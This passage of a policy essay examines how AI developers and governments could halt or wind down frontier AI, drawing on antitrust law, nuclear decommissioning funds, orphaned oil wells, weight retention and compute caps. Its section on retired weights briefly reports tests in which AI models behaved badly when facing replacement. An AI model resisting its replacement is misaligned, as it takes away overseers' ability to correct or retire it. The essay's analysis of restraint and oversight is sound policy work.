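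Investors might sue. The essay's author believes closure would be legal for Anthropic but is less sure about OpenAI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a board can stop the development of new models without a shareholder vote but normally needs one to dissolve the company.

If an institution is wound down, its staff could continue the work elsewhere. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to join Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The episode shows that a board's legal authority may have little effect if its staff can leave together, although this board was not trying to close the company.

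The state might also take the weights of an organisation that closes. One commenter expected the US government to demand the weights, chips and research for national security and give them to another contractor. Another thought there was about a 50% chance that this would not happen, and doubted that officials could build an organisation as capable as the one that had closed.

A company could instead stop developing stronger models and keep serving the ones it has. This would send a weaker signal, but it would preserve revenue and safety research and give staff less reason to leave. This plan handles most of these objections better, though it does not stop rivals from moving ahead.

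Amodei has said that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but this statement has its own commitment problem. As with its training delay, Anthropic would judge the evidence itself, and by then it might have more money and influence at stake than ever. Its leaders' sincerity today is therefore only weak evidence of what they would do.

### The legal risk of stopping together

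Companies could avoid the disadvantage of stopping first by stopping together, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. The subscribers want an injunction and triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). For example, if slower progress had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, their loss would be $240 million and triple damages would be $720 million.

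*Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on public statements:

1. On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to coordinate. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations.
2. The leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).
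3. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.
4. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The subscribers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake or object to a company slowing down by itself. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, since companies may lawfully make similar choices independently. Talks about safety are not necessarily an agreement to slow down, so the case may well fail.

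Good intentions would be a weak defence if the subscribers did prove an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. A contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites that case as a reason not to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. The law therefore gives companies the most freedom when they act alone, which is also when they lose the most by stopping.

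### Who could make stopping less costly

The AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions have found little sympathy in Washington. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that, in his personal view, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of them. The administration has since called the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. These suspicions are reasonable, because a slowdown among the leading companies could also protect them from competition.

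Most of the Chamber's experts oppose an exemption but would welcome official guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The Department of Justice can offer such guidance in a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. But the letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit, and the department can change its mind.

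Congress could offer firmer protection. Since 1984 it has let research joint ventures that notify the government owe only actual damages in antitrust suits, instead of triple damages. It could extend similar treatment to safety agreements that a regulator has approved and can end. A law that imposed the limits in those agreements on every frontier developer would be better still, because companies would not need to agree with each other and no domestic rival could go ahead with what the others had given up.

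Companies can deal with investors themselves. One commenter on the closure essay proposed that, before selling shares to the public, an AI company give itself the option to shut down. Its charter could name the evidence that would require it to stop and give the decision to trustees who own no shares. Investors would then know the risk when they bought, and others could enforce a statement like Amodei's.

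Protection against seizure is much harder to arrange. Congress could forbid the government to run a surrendered model, but a later Congress could repeal the law, and Ukraine's experience shows that an assurance without penalties may offer little protection. Splitting the encryption keys among several custodians would prevent any one official from quietly restarting the model, but not a government willing to compel all the custodians to hand over their parts. Washington is also unlikely to let a foreign custodian hold part of the key to a model with military uses.

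Someone also has to be able to enforce the promises made to the company. A dissolved company can't go to court, much as a personalist regime leaves no party behind to protect its former leader. The company would need to set up and fund a trust to enforce the promises before it closes. A company that keeps serving its existing models can defend its own interests, but like Chile's army, it also keeps the means to reverse the settlement. The guarantees it receives should therefore expire on a set date, and end early if it resumes forbidden work.

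None of these protections should cancel the claims of people the company has already harmed. Spain's parliament gave up the victims' right to see officials prosecuted, and families were still searching for bodies more than forty years later. A government could protect an AI company from lawsuits over its decision to stop and still leave it liable for what its models did before.

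## Paying for the clean-up after closure

A residual liability is a cost or danger that remains after an institution or system has stopped operating, such as a radioactive reactor or a leaking oil well. The cost usually falls due after the income that could have covered it has ended, and claims against a closed company are worth little if it has no money left. Unless the owner saves for the cost in advance, someone else, usually the taxpayer, pays it later.

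### From shutdown to release of the site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors and goes on supervising them after they close. The federal rules in eCFR's *Termination of license* and the plainer account in NRC's *Backgrounder on Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants* set out the steps:

1. The owner notifies the NRC within 30 days of deciding to close the reactor for good. Once it has also certified that the fuel is out of the reactor, its licence no longer allows it to run the plant.
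2. Within two years of shutdown, the owner submits a plan with a schedule and a cost estimate, and the NRC holds a public meeting nearby.
3. Ninety days after the NRC receives the plan, the owner may start removing major parts. It can instead keep the plant under guard and dismantle it later, when it is less radioactive.
4. At least two years before the licence is due to end, the owner submits a plan for the remaining work and a final radiation survey.
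5. If the survey shows that the site is clean enough, the NRC ends the licence. For unrestricted use, the remaining radiation must expose a person to less than 25 millirem a year, under a tenth of what Americans receive from natural sources.

Decommissioning must normally finish within 60 years of shutdown. The NRC chose that limit in 1988 to allow 50 years for radioactivity to decay and 10 for dismantling (Nuclear News, *NRC proposes rule for decommissioning timelines, groundwater protection*, 2026). In September 2026 the NRC proposed keeping the limit but making extensions easier to get.

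Spent fuel often stays at a nuclear plant's site after the plant closes. Owners' closure plans relied on the federal government to collect the fuel, as it had contracted to do, but the government never built the underground repository it planned. Owners therefore store the fuel on a small guarded plot and sue the government for the cost. The Energy Communities Alliance reports that the government estimated its remaining liability at $38.6 billion in September 2025.

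A closed nuclear plant can also reopen if nobody has dismantled it. Palisades, in Michigan, returned to operating status in August 2025, and the government has lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island.

### Saving for a date that may come early

Owners must arrange the money before a reactor starts up. For the more common American type, between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts of heat, NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* sets this minimum in millions of 1986 dollars:

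minimum = 75 + 0.0088 × thermal power in megawatts

Larger reactors of this type need $105 million each for clean-up. Owners update the figure every year to reflect changes in the costs of labour, energy and waste burial. By the end of 2024, it had reached $549 million for each of the four reactors at Vogtle in Georgia.

The money goes into an account that the owner does not control. Some owners deposit the full amount at the start or provide a guarantee. Regulated utilities can pay in gradually because they can recover the cost from customers. After shutdown, an owner can spend only small fixed shares of the minimum until it gives the NRC a detailed cost estimate for the site.

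By the end of 2024 the funds held about $84 billion for 94 operating reactors and $11.5 billion for 23 that had closed, according to NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026). NRC staff found no shortfalls among the operating reactors, but they say the minimum covers most of the cost, but not all of it. The difference can be large. NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* gives a minimum of $550 million for one reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania and a detailed estimate of $921 million for the other.

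The funds also depend on financial markets. The investment consultancy Callan found that their coverage of estimated costs rose from 82.5% in 2022 to almost 100% in 2024, largely because share prices had risen. A market crash could reverse much of that gain.

To build up a future cost *C* over *T* years at a real return *r*, meaning the return after inflation, an owner has to pay in each year:

A = C × r ÷ ((1 + r)^T − 1)

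For $1 billion over 40 years at 2%, the most that the NRC normally lets owners assume, the payment is about $16.6 million. The owner pays in $662 million altogether and investment returns supply the rest. If the plant closes early, it loses both the remaining payments and the years of growth. The owner could then leave the plant in storage and wait for the fund to grow:

| Plant closes after | Fund holds | Still missing | Wait until the fund reaches $1 billion |
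|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $86 million | $914 million | 124 years |
| 10 years | $181 million | $819 million | 86 years |
| 25 years | $530 million | $470 million | 32 years |
| 40 years | $1 billion | Nothing | None |

The actual waits would be longer, because these figures exclude the cost of guarding the plant and any real-terms rise in the cost of dismantling it. Even so, a plant that closes after 25 years could wait long enough and still meet the 60-year limit, while one that closes after ten could not.

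The clean-up funds for Vogtle's two newest reactors, which started up in 2023 and 2024, held only $39 million and $24 million when the NRC last checked. This doesn't break the rules, because the owners have almost 40 years left to save. If the reactors closed tomorrow, the NRC would decide case by case how quickly the owners had to find the rest. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* on closed plants shows that the fund for Fermi 1, a small closed reactor in Michigan, is $24.4 million short and that the owner has covered the gap with a guarantee. Such a guarantee works only while the company behind it is solvent.

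### Britain's public budget and America's abandoned wells

Britain's oldest nuclear sites have no fund set aside for clean-up, and their builders did not design them with dismantling in mind. The government pays most of the cost as it arises. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the state body responsible for the sites, spent £4.1 billion in the year to March 2026, of which £3.1 billion came from the government and the rest from commercial work, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

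The authority puts the cost of the remaining work at £114.5 billion, up from £112.2 billion a year earlier. This figure is discounted, so it counts a pound due far in the future as less than a pound due now. Without discounting, the estimate rose by £49.5 billion in one year. Much of the increase came from work that will start later or take longer, partly because public money is tight, and each year of delay adds a year of guarding and repairing old buildings.

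At one group of sites, the authority moved the final clearance date from 2110 to 2130. The delay added £5.9 billion to the undiscounted cost but reduced the discounted estimate by £0.5 billion, because other payments moved further into the future. A minister who looked only at the discounted estimate would think the delay had saved money.

Britain has a fund for cleaning up the newer nuclear power stations that the French company EDF runs. It held about £20.7 billion in March 2025 and had paid out £2.4 billion, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025). Taxpayers had to add more than £10 billion in the early 2020s, so the separate fund did not ensure that the industry paid the whole bill.

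Oil and gas companies on US federal land must post a bond, which the government can use if they fail to plug their wells. Until 2024, the minimum was $10,000 for all of a company's wells on one lease, set in 1960, or $25,000 for all its wells in a state, set in 1951. A company with 100 wells in one state could therefore post $250 per well. The average bond that the Government Accountability Office found in 2019 was $2,122 per well, while the average clean-up cost is about $71,000 (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025).

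If the owner goes bankrupt and nobody else is liable, the well becomes an orphan and the government has to clean it up. States had counted at least 15,913 orphaned wells on federal and tribal land by the end of 2021. GAO had earlier estimated that bankruptcies on federal land could cost between $46 million and $333 million, according to AP's *Cleanup of Abandoned Oil, Gas Wells Could Cost US*. The range was wide because nobody knew what each site would cost to clean up.

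The sums are much larger offshore, where the government holds about $3.5 billion in bonds against a potential clean-up cost of $40 billion to $70 billion, according to a GAO report summarised in Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* article. Companies had missed the deadline for more than 40% of the wells they were supposed to plug. In Texas, the cost of plugging the state's orphaned wells has grown by an average of 22% a year since 2016, according to the research group IEEFA, because there are more of them, they are deeper and the work has become more expensive.

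The 2024 reform raised the federal minimums to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) reports that the government proposed returning to the old amounts in July 2026.

Not every clean-up is worth its cost, however. In *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, Raimi and Cilento (2026) compared costs of about $145 million across six states with benefits of $30 million to $40 million, mostly from higher property values. They warn that their data are very limited, but think the benefits would usually exceed the costs if the most harmful wells, such as those leaking a lot of methane, were plugged first.

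### What a withdrawn AI system leaves behind

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives that name to the lasting effects of an AI system on institutions, people and data after an organisation has withdrawn it. The paper distinguishes six kinds and offers a question to identify each:

| Kind of debris | What remains | Question for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust | Do outsiders distrust the institution even if the system never affected them? |
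| Accountability | Repairs that nobody is responsible for | Can the institution name the person responsible today? |
| Capability | Lost skills | Could staff do the task well without the system? |
| Data | Wrong or biased records | Do the records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Does the work still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
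| Equity | Harm to particular people | Are they still suffering from its past decisions? |

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims, and the algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. That year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Strict laws and harsh officials also contributed to the harm.

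Frimpong's other example is a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped after the tool learned to mark down women's applications. Frimpong admits that nobody has documented any lasting effect on Amazon's hiring, so the case shows only that such effects are plausible.

The paper proposes a protocol for withdrawing a system. The organisation would:

1. record why it is withdrawing the system, and save its outputs and decision logs;
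2. review past incidents and check for lasting effects on data, routines, skills and trust;
3. keep a way for people to challenge past decisions and seek compensation;
4. name someone responsible for the remaining risks;
5. make the repairs, tell the public and keep a record of the lessons.

Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol, and neither the Dutch authority nor Amazon used it. A useful first test would be to have several auditors apply it separately to the same withdrawn system and see whether they agree. Under the protocol, organisations would write down evidence that could be used against them in court, so Frimpong expects few to adopt it voluntarily. Frimpong suggests that regulators and large customers require it and that the law protect honest disclosure, as it does in aviation.

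### Keeping or deleting retired weights

A developer also has to decide what to do with the model itself. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly or put to significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, the possibility that models have interests that matter morally, and tests in which models had behaved badly when they faced replacement. Elon Musk's company xAI had published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, in August 2025. Publication makes the model very unlikely to be lost, but it also means that nobody can now delete every copy.

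The law sometimes requires a developer to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But if a developer deletes a model as soon as a problem appears, investigators may be unable to find out what went wrong, and people the model harmed may lose evidence. Saved outputs and logs help, but nobody can use them to test how the model would have responded to other inputs.

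Keeping the weights means guarding them. Storage is cheap, but security needs staff and regular checks for as long as the file exists. If guarding an archive costs $5 million a year, the fund needed to pay for it forever at a real return of 2% is:

$5 million ÷ 0.02 = $250 million

If the developer deletes the weights after ten years, about $45 million is enough. A developer can usually choose when to stop paying, unlike the foundation for the Ruhr's old coal mines, which has to pay forever.

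Delay may also reduce the danger, as it does with a reactor. Once anyone can download a better model, a thief gains little from stealing an old one. But during a long halt to AI development, a retired model could remain among the most dangerous in the world for decades, which strengthens the case for deleting it.

For most models, the best compromise is probably to keep one encrypted copy offline until lawsuits and investigations are over, and then review whether to delete it. Reviewers should keep a model with dangerous abilities only if they have a strong reason. A model's morally important interests could be such a reason, but the evidence that models have them is still very uncertain. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models lasts only as long as the company does, so a custodian would have to take over if it closed.

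### Which AI costs could someone fund in advance?

A developer can estimate and save for the cost of guarding weights, moving essential customers, keeping logs and handling appeals, but it can't count on having decades to save, as a nuclear utility does. The closing AI company in the earlier example needed a reserve of $520 million. Saving that amount at 2% would take $8.6 million a year over 40 years, but $170 million a year over three. An AI company may fail within a few years and cannot make its customers cover a shortfall, so it should deposit most of the money before it takes on essential customers.

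The amount should rise with the number of those customers, and the regulator should update it every year, or it will become as inadequate as the old bonds for oil wells. An AI fund should also avoid AI shares, which would probably fall just when AI companies were failing. Federal rules likewise stop many nuclear funds from buying shares in companies that own reactors. Since AI companies now make up much of the stock market, government bonds would be safer than an ordinary index fund.

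Compensation for wrong decisions is harder to estimate. In principle the expected bill is:

number of decisions × share that are wrong × average harm from a wrong decision

The Dutch authority could have counted its decisions, but it did not know how many were wrong. To find out, an organisation needs people to check a random sample while the system is running. Skills are also easier to maintain than to rebuild. A hospital could have its radiologists read some X-rays without AI every week, which would cost little compared with retraining them after the AI is withdrawn.

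No company could save enough to cover the worst cases, such as an attack that kills thousands of people with the help of a stolen model. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare such cases with nuclear accidents. A 1957 law limits the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents to the insurance it can get. The law assures victims of quick payment up to that limit but doesn't reduce the damage an accident could do. Kierans and colleagues also note that nuclear operators remain liable if poor security lets someone else cause harm, and they favour a similar rule for AI.

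That rule would be of little use against a company that no longer exists. Regulators could require AI developers to buy insurance that continues for some years after they close. The insurance would not cover the largest disasters, but the insurer would have a reason to check that someone was still guarding the weights or had destroyed them.

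## Where the comparison with AI fails

A lesson from a past wind-down can be wrong about the past, either because the case became famous for unusual reasons or because nobody can tell which of several causes mattered. Even an accurate lesson may not apply to AI.

### What a few famous cases can prove

People who look for precedents usually start with successes, such as South Africa, the standard example of nuclear disarmament. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, and only South Africa built its own and then gave them up.

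Studying only successes also hides what caused them. If 80 of 100 orderly wind-downs had a fixed closing date, but so did 80 of 100 disorderly ones, there is no sign that the date helped. Someone who studied only the orderly ones could wrongly conclude that it did. Adding disasters such as Iraq or Lehman Brothers improves the comparison, but famous disasters are unusual too, and hardly anyone writes about closures that went slightly wrong.

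Knowing the outcome makes it look more predictable than it was. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that several leading figures of the early nuclear age doubted that anyone could prevent the spread. The weapons spread less than feared, and it is easy to mistake that luck for skill. Failures also look more predictable in hindsight. California's freeze on retail electricity prices looks reckless now, but when the state adopted it, people generally expected wholesale prices to stay well below the frozen price.

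Causes also tend to occur together. LIBOR's regulators gave years of notice, had a replacement ready, held power over the banks and got help from Congress. USAID's closure had almost none of these advantages, so comparing the two cannot show which one mattered most. Observing every combination of these four factors would require at least 2⁴ = 16 comparable closures.

History provides too few of the largest wind-downs to show how likely they are to last. Four states have given up all their nuclear weapons, and none has since built new ones. Even if each had had a 50% chance of rebuilding, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that none did. Three of the four inherited their weapons from the Soviet Union, so they hardly count as separate tests. Counting them as one case leaves two cases and raises the probability to 1 in 4.

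The evidence is much better for some parts of a wind-down. Thousands of people received grants, training or severance pay, and researchers could use lotteries and eligibility cutoffs to test whether this support caused the outcomes they saw. A planner can therefore be fairly confident that small grants kept Soviet scientists in research, but much less confident about why South Africa's disarmament went smoothly.

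### Two reviews of the analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works, found through academic databases and web searches, that use nuclear history to advise on AI. It groups them by subject into the early control of a new technology, international security, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. The work on domestic safety was fairly optimistic, because regulators already know how to license reactors and investigate accidents. Proposals for an AI version of the IAEA met heavy criticism, because software is harder to track than uranium, companies lead the research, and governments do not agree on the danger.

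Hatz concludes that nuclear institutions can't be copied directly for AI because AI isn't similar enough to the nuclear case. But she thinks the comparison is still useful because it provides precise terms for describing strategic rivalry, helps people avoid repeating plans that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss.

But warnings also need some similarity between the cases. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to one of the reviewed studies, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That is a warning for AI only if China would see an American proposal the same way, which seems likely but is a judgement about China today. Hatz also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample probably underrepresents writers who think nuclear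 history has no lessons for it.

Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI and because they differ from each other. That is a good way to test those proposals but a poor way to find the best precedent. His verdict is that none of the four fits AI as a whole, and that the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like:

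| If AI is | The most useful model is |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can control | Nuclear technology |
| Low in risk | The Internet |
| Very dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering, with encryption as a warning |

US export controls failed to stop encryption software from spreading, so Vermeer advised against policies that depend heavily on controlling software or model weights. He also thought that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail without agreement on the risks, and noted that even many signatories of the 2023 call for a pause had ignored it. Support for slowing down has grown since he wrote, including inside AI companies.

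Frontier AI in 2026 fits the first row fairly well. If it becomes cheap to build and stays dangerous, it will move to the last row, where Vermeer is much less useful than inspections and treaties.

### Copies and outside rivals

*The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why governments could struggle to contain a dangerous model after a developer has trained it. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training produces many copies, because developers spread the model across many chips and save checkpoints. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. Barnett says that verifying that weights have been deleted is an unsolved problem.

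Rivals matter more for AI than for most domestic wind-downs. When Germany closed its coal mines, it could buy coal from abroad and was no less safe. If one country stops developing AI, another may take the lead and build a dangerous model that could harm people everywhere.

The equipment for this already exists outside the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s in May, and that frontier developers were using less than half of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1% of that total could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. The owners would also need good methods, data and staff, but a limit that applied only to today's leaders would leave most of the hardware unrestricted.

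### A fixed cap buys more every year

Most precedents involved reducing something people could already count, such as warheads, bases or tonnes of CFCs. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage in any year, so a limit in tonnes stays equally strict over time. A fixed limit on training compute becomes less strict, because developers keep finding ways to achieve more with the same number of operations.

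This improvement is called algorithmic efficiency. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

Recent estimates for language models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then used this relation:

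capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, because the models in each family differed in size but shared the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

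exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a fixed cap of 10²⁶ operations would after two years buy what first needed:

10²⁶ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain at all to 50-fold a year, while Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The last column below shows how long it would take before 16 H100 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored, could match today's 10²⁶ run with a year of training:

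| Yearly gain | What 10²⁶ operations buy after two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | What first needed 9 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 years |
| 6-fold | What first needed 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 years |
| 60-fold | What first needed 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 years |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because many new methods help large training runs more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested six years of public improvements in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest size, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over the six years, or less than twofold a year. Their result suggests that a ban on algorithm research would miss much of the progress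 unless it also covered work on data.

Anthropic has since shown that a cap at 10²⁶ operations might restrain little. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

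Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this tenfold reduction from 10²⁶ offsets only about 15 months of progress.

The commenter backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) thinks the disclosure is bad news for Plan A, which would publish new algorithms on the assumption that only monitored data centres could use them dangerously. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models, and that the strongest may have needed more compute. They could both be right, in which case Plan A would still work for a time, but not for as long as its designers hoped.

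Companies could instead limit capability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. A company would cross each limit only when it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms. But Kaplan notes that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

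### AI that speeds up its own development

Unlike coal mines, AI models increasingly help to design better successors. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other outsiders cannot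 check it.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds a similar trend at OpenAI, where pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. That figure comes from 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code, and loss falling seven times faster does not mean that usefulness is rising seven times faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the speed-up at Anthropic is below half, because the company would also have increased the compute available for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

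speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by about 46%. The pace of progress doubles only if research compute doubles too. If this is right, a cap on research compute would slow the feedback loop considerably, though AI might learn to get more from each experiment.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) believes that Anthropic has already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration that its own safety policy sets. Anthropic says only that it may soon pass it. Even if Anthropic is right, the industry could be moving faster by the time a regulator finishes a review begun this year.

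### Could governments lose the ability to act?

*The Closing Window* asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. Barnett starts from an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, with a cap on training, monitored chips and limits on research. He then identifies 15 developments that could make it much harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each:

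| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training algorithms; new kinds of AI that need much less training compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
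| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends that governments act early:

1. Find existing AI chips, build location tracking into new ones, and favour cloud access over sales to many small buyers.
2. Keep chip manufacturing in a few places, partly through export controls.
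3. Develop ways to monitor chips that can resist attack by a state.
4. Track AI capabilities through compulsory reports, audits, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps resident inspectors.
5. Build enough trust with China for each side to verify the other.

None of these recommendations would stop AI development, and most would also help governments that wanted only a short delay or tighter security. They are therefore easier to accept than the halt Barnett's institute favours. However, he bases his ratings of reversibility on judgement and gives no probabilities, and a warning that the point of no return could be close and invisible would sound equally convincing in any year. Steering small buyers towards the cloud would also strengthen large technology companies, some of which develop AI, and Barnett lists AI companies' influence as a danger.

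### Why restraint may still be possible

Frontier companies still behave as if they need enormous numbers of chips. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that compute serves customers, so the total doesn't show how much one training run needs. But developers also use compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

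Even if Anthropic trains a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, others may not be able to do the same. The company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. Skilled researchers and advanced chip factories also remain scarce, and Barnett himself thinks a new way of making chips is unlikely to appear soon. These facts make restraint feasible for now, though efficient methods can leak and skilled people can change employers.

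Some past agreements limited capabilities that were still growing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped its members from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped keep the number of nuclear states far below what Kennedy had feared. The United States and the Soviet Union later accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But arms control slowed and redirected the competition more than it stopped it. The test ban left underground tests legal, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

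The pause in recombinant DNA research, which Vermeer cites as a success, is a weaker reply than it first appears. It worked among scientists who published their research, but it had no means of detecting those who did not. Soviet scientists joined the consensus at the 1975 conference that ended the pause, while their government was secretly building its biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering.

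### Which lessons weaken and which reverse

A difference weakens a precedent if the old method would still help but would achieve less:

| Precedent | What weakens it for AI |
|---|---|
| Base closure commissions | One country's law cannot bind developers elsewhere |
| Montreal Protocol limits | A fixed amount of compute buys more capability each year, so the limit has to keep falling |
| South Africa's uranium accounts | Inspectors can count chips but cannot find every copy of the weights |
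| Grants to Soviet scientists | Paying researchers to avoid dangerous work helps less as AI does more of the research |

Some differences between AI and past wind-downs reverse a lesson, so that following it would make matters worse. The clearest example is the lesson to give long notice. Markets needed more than four years to prepare for the end of LIBOR, and customers of a retiring AI model also benefit from notice. But if governments gave developers four and a half years' notice of a cap on training, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would reduce the compute needed for a given capability about 3,000-fold before the cap took effect. Developers would also have a reason to train their most powerful models before the deadline.

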